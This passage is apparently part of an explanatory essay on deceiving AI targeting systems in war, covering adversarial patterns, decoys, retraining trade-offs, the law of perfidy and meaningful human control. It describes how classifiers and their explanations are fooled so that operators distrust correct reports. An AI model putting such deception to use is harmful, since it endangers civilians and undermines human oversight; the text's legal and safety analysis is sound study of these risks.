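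Kwik writes that this could happen with current technology. The motive is believable, but the technical claim goes beyond the evidence. The turtle that was actually tested fooled an image classifier in photographs. The guns would have to make the same mistake about a figurine in somebody's hand, at a distance. The opponent would also probably have to rely on a black-box attack, which rarely worked in the test of commercial cars.

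### Civilians as unplanned unusual inputs

The analogy with driving crashes may hold better for accidental strikes on civilians than the objection allows. Suppose a family flees a town in a van with mattresses and a stovepipe tied to the roof, and a detector gives the van a high score for "rocket launcher". The family did not arrange the load to fool a weapon, so the van is an unusual input that nobody planned, like the trailer near Williston. The chance of such a mistake is part of the detector's average error, which we can learn about from accidents, rather than its error on inputs an enemy has chosen to fool it.

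Deception can therefore make misses much more common without adding false alarms about civilians. In an invented example, 50 military trucks and 1,000 civilian lorries use a road. The detector finds 98% of the trucks and mistakes 1% of the lorries for military trucks, so it reports 49 trucks and ten lorries. The army then paints all its trucks, and the detector misses half of them. It now reports 25 trucks and the same ten lorries, so the miss rate has risen from 2% to 50% but the number of civilians in danger has not changed.

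This assumes that the drone's users launch fewer weapons when they find fewer targets. They might instead launch 59 weapons either way, with each one searching similar traffic until it finds something to hit. Lorries made up 17% of the reports before the painting and 29% after it, so the number of weapons that hit lorries would rise from ten to about 17. Hiding military trucks can therefore shift fire onto civilians even if nobody intends it. A weapon that can end its search without striking anything would avoid much of this effect.

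The argument also depends on applying crash evidence to civilians in war, but that evidence applies only in part. At Tempe, the car killed a woman because it failed to recognise her. A weapon that mistakes a civilian for a target makes the opposite error, a false alarm, and the closest match in Cummings's figures is a car that brakes when nothing is there. Tempe more closely resembles a strike on a real target in which the weapon fails to detect people standing beside the target.

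A car also doesn't have to determine what a truck is being used for. Under *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which sets out many of the rules protecting civilians in wars between states, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A truck full of shells is a lawful target and an identical truck full of potatoes is not, but no detector can tell them apart from the outside. Crash evidence could therefore understate wrongful strikes even if nobody tried to deceive the weapon.

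### How deception reaches civilians anyway

The risk of a false alarm depends on how much civilians look like targets, and the enemy decides what the targets look like. The enemy can therefore raise that risk even if civilians don't change their own appearance. If enemy soldiers start moving ammunition in bakery vans, the drone's users can let the vans pass or add them to the target list. If they add them, bakers driving their usual vans will also look like targets.

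Decoys can harm civilians more directly. In Kosovo, decoys far from roads and other infrastructure were less credible, so an army has reason to put future decoys beside roads and buildings, where people are more likely to be. A strike on one of these decoys may kill people nearby. An accident rate could not predict these deaths, because the enemy places decoys only to attract fire, and the number of deaths depends partly on how many decoys it sets out, as in the earlier decoy calculation.

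Deception can also lead to wrongful strikes in a less obvious way, through retraining. Geert De Cubber warned in comments to RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not also pick out school buses, which is a reason to keep target classes narrow. But an enemy that keeps changing its paint gives the developer a reason to widen those classes.

The next table continues the example of the road, with all 50 military trucks painted. The numbers are again invented.

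| Detector | Military trucks found, of 50 | Civilian lorries accepted, of 1,000 | Lorries as a share of all reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Retrained on pictures of the paint | 45 | 12 | 21% |
| Retrained to ignore colour | 45 | 60 | 57% |

Retraining on pictures of the paint does civilians little harm, because few civilian lorries look like that, but it stops working when the army changes the pattern. A detector that ignores colour still works after a repaint, but it has to rely more on shape, and military and civilian lorries often have the same shape. In this example, it puts six times as many civilian lorries in danger as the original detector did. A developer could reduce that danger by adding many pictures of civilian lorries to the training data as examples of what not to report, but this helps only if the two kinds of lorry look different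 in some way besides colour.

The danger also exists on real roads. RFE/RL reports that Ukraine's drone campaign has destroyed trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share, though it gives no figures for civilian vehicles hit. Ukraine says a human authorises every strike, and that person could reject many of the trucks that a broad detector accepts.

Crash evidence is therefore most useful for predicting wrongful strikes when the detector is still as its developers first trained it. It becomes less useful as the two sides respond to each other, even though the civilians on the road are not trying to deceive anyone.

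### Ruses and perfidy

The law forbids some kinds of deception to protect civilians from their effects. Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* permits ruses of war, such as camouflage and decoys, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects you, or him, while intending to betray that confidence. Examples include faking a surrender, a wound or civilian status.

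Painting a truck with stripes is therefore lawful, but soldiers who pose as bakers to get close to a checkpoint and shoot the guards commit perfidy. The law is less clear about a bakery van that only carries ammunition. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, conclude that software defending a military computer network seems permitted to disguise it as civilian for purely defensive purposes, because the treaty bans feigning civilian status mainly when it is used to kill, injure or capture. The same reasoning might cover the van. However, Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while preparing and carrying out an attack, except in some situations where they carry their arms openly. Soldiers delivering shells for an imminent attack could break that rule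 even if they shoot nobody from the van.

The rules are stricter for protective emblems such as the red cross. Kwik and Wiese read the ban on misusing them as absolute, so an army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck would break it even if the sign fooled no one.

A weapon's user must still take precautions when the enemy is disguised. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that it is not. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one, and the Air Force's missile-recognition trial showed that a detector's confidence score is a poor measure of such doubt. Under Article 51, one side's violations, such as using civilians as shields, do not release the other side from its duties towards civilians, so finding soldiers in one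 bakery van does not make every bakery van a lawful target.

### Whether a machine can be a victim of perfidy

Article 37 refers to an adversary's "confidence" and to leading "him to believe" something. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) reports that lawyers generally understood perfidy's central concepts of belief, confidence and trust to require a conscious mental state. If that reading is correct, soldiers could make an autonomous weapon classify them as aid workers, then walk up to its owners and shoot them without committing perfidy, as long as no person was deceived.

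In 2024 Kwik tentatively preferred this reading. He took "adversary" to mean a human, because a machine only executes its programming and cannot be fooled. He saw a stronger case for perfidy if the false label persuaded a human operator to cancel a strike.

By June 2026 he had joined Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in arguing for a wider reading of the ban on perfidy, in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes. The defenders' software classifies it as medical and recommends holding fire, and minutes later the convoy releases attack drones that kill people. They accept that the software believed nothing, but argue that it relied on the signal in the sense that matters, because it held back an otherwise lawful attack as the law requires for a medical convoy. They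 would apply the existing ban to anyone who deliberately designs or directs a system to exploit that restraint and cause human harm.

Their main reason is a "compliance paradox": the more reliably a weapon holds fire when it detects protective signals, the easier it is to exploit. If such exploitation were lawful, armies would have an incentive to make their weapons disregard the signals, and real medical convoys would lose their protection. This is a legal version of De Cubber's bus problem, since in both cases the response to a disguise endangers the people it imitates.

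The wider reading fits the purpose of the ban better than its wording, which still uses the word "believe". It would also do little to stop an enemy willing to break the law, so the incentive to ignore the signals would remain. A technical remedy may help with some signals. According to Kwik and Wiese, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is testing a digital emblem that uses certificates to prove it is genuine. They propose it for computer systems, and it would do nothing for a van filmed from above.

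Optimised attacks also complicate the question of intent. Suppose an army finds a uniform pattern that stops the enemy's weapon from firing. Without access to the weapon, the army may never learn whether the software labels its soldiers "bush" or "Red Cross staff". Kwik says that an intent to abuse legal protection would be easier to establish if the army had set out to produce the protected label. An army that knew only that the pattern worked might not have committed perfidy, even if the software had labelled its soldiers as Red Cross staff.

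### When a countermeasure counts as an attack

Perfidy concerns what a deceiver pretends to be, but Kwik's main question in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* is who has to protect civilians when a deceived weapon fires. The answer depends on who counts as the attacker, because only the attacker has to judge beforehand whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

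The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and putting up a sticker is not in itself violent. Lawyers faced the same problem with cyber operations, which consist of harmless-looking code. Many now ask whether an operation has violent effects and whether its author intended or could foresee them. Kwik applies that test to his strategies.

- **Steering fire on purpose** is an attack by the deceiver. In his turtle story, handing out the figurines is an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupier's guns, and therefore unlawful. Making a weapon fire on its own side's tanks can be lawful, but the deceiver first has to take an attacker's precautions for any civilians nearby.
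- **Causing false alarms without caring where they land, or lowering accuracy in general,** is an attack if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm. The same pattern might qualify in a city but not in an open field.
- **Hiding** is normally not an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. Kwik mentions a broader reading under which serious damage to the enemy's military capacity would be enough, but he thinks this would make little practical difference, because hiding adds little risk to civilians.

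The road example suggests that hiding can add more risk than Kwik allows if the weapon's user responds by searching for longer or widening the detector's target class. But the harm then depends on the user's own decisions, so it would be hard to blame on the crew that painted the truck.

Kwik goes further on foreseeable harm than the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding expert statement of the law. As he reads the manual, someone who interferes with a weapon is responsible if they choose its target, or intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will strike indiscriminately, the manual appears to leave the attacker's duties with the weapon's user. Kwik would transfer those duties to the deceiver in that case too, because even a careful user may be unable to notice an optimised pattern before it takes effect.

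That reason is much weaker for ordinary decoys, which his framework does not cover. Suppose an army puts an inflatable rocket launcher beside a block of flats and a drone strikes it. The army could foresee the strike as easily as if it had used a computed pattern, but a person looking closely might have recognised the launcher as a fake. Under the traditional rule, the strike remains an attack by the side that sent the drone. Article 58 still requires the decoy's owner to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations as far as is feasible, which seems to count against placing the decoy there. But the weapon's user bears most of the responsibility when the weapon is deceived near civilians in this way, which is the most familiar one.

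Even when the deceiver counts as the attacker, the weapon's user has to keep monitoring the weapon, make it resistant to deception and intervene if it endangers civilians. Kwik limits this duty to deceptions that the user can foresee and identify. A deceiver who does not count as the attacker still has to take constant care to spare civilians, and may not use a pattern that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street.

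Any of this would be hard to prove after a strike. Much depends on what the deceiver knew or intended, and the deceiver can quickly remove a pattern once it has worked. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the countermeasure's technical design, but usually only the weapon's owner has the records needed to work out what went wrong.

### What human control has to cover

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that these attacks change what meaningful human control over a weapon requires. The title refers to an experiment in which small changes to pictures of school buses made a neural network classify them as ostriches. No human operator would make that mistake, so they see human control as a "fail-safe". As with the striped trucks, human control is better at preventing wrongful strikes than missed targets.

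An operator who is meant to catch errors needs to know what data the machine is processing and why it suggests a target. Amoroso and colleagues warn that an enemy could also attack the machine's explanations. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still classified it correctly, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. Explanations like that could lead an operator to reject correct reports or stop using the explanations altogether.

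They make a similar point about the ICRC's position that states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon might meet that standard in testing but suddenly fail it under attack. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Amoroso and colleagues take this to mean that a human must make the decision and the software can only advise, but an enemy can still corrupt the advice.

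They conclude that rules should require a high level of human control as a precaution, because nobody knows which weaknesses researchers or enemies will discover next. They also support a proposal for weapons to automatically record how operators were involved in each engagement. An inspector could tell from these records whether a human had really made the decision. If the records included sensor data, they could also supply some of the evidence needed for Kwik's test.

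The experiments with the bus and the truck altered image files, so the digital-to-physical gap applies to both. The warning about explanations also matters less when the operator can see the target clearly, because an operator who sees a school bus can reject the strike without an explanation. Human control is weaker protection when the image is as ambiguous to a person as it is to the machine. An operator who sees only the roof of a bakery van cannot tell whether it holds bread or shells. Someone has to find out where the van came from and who loaded it before the weapon can strike.
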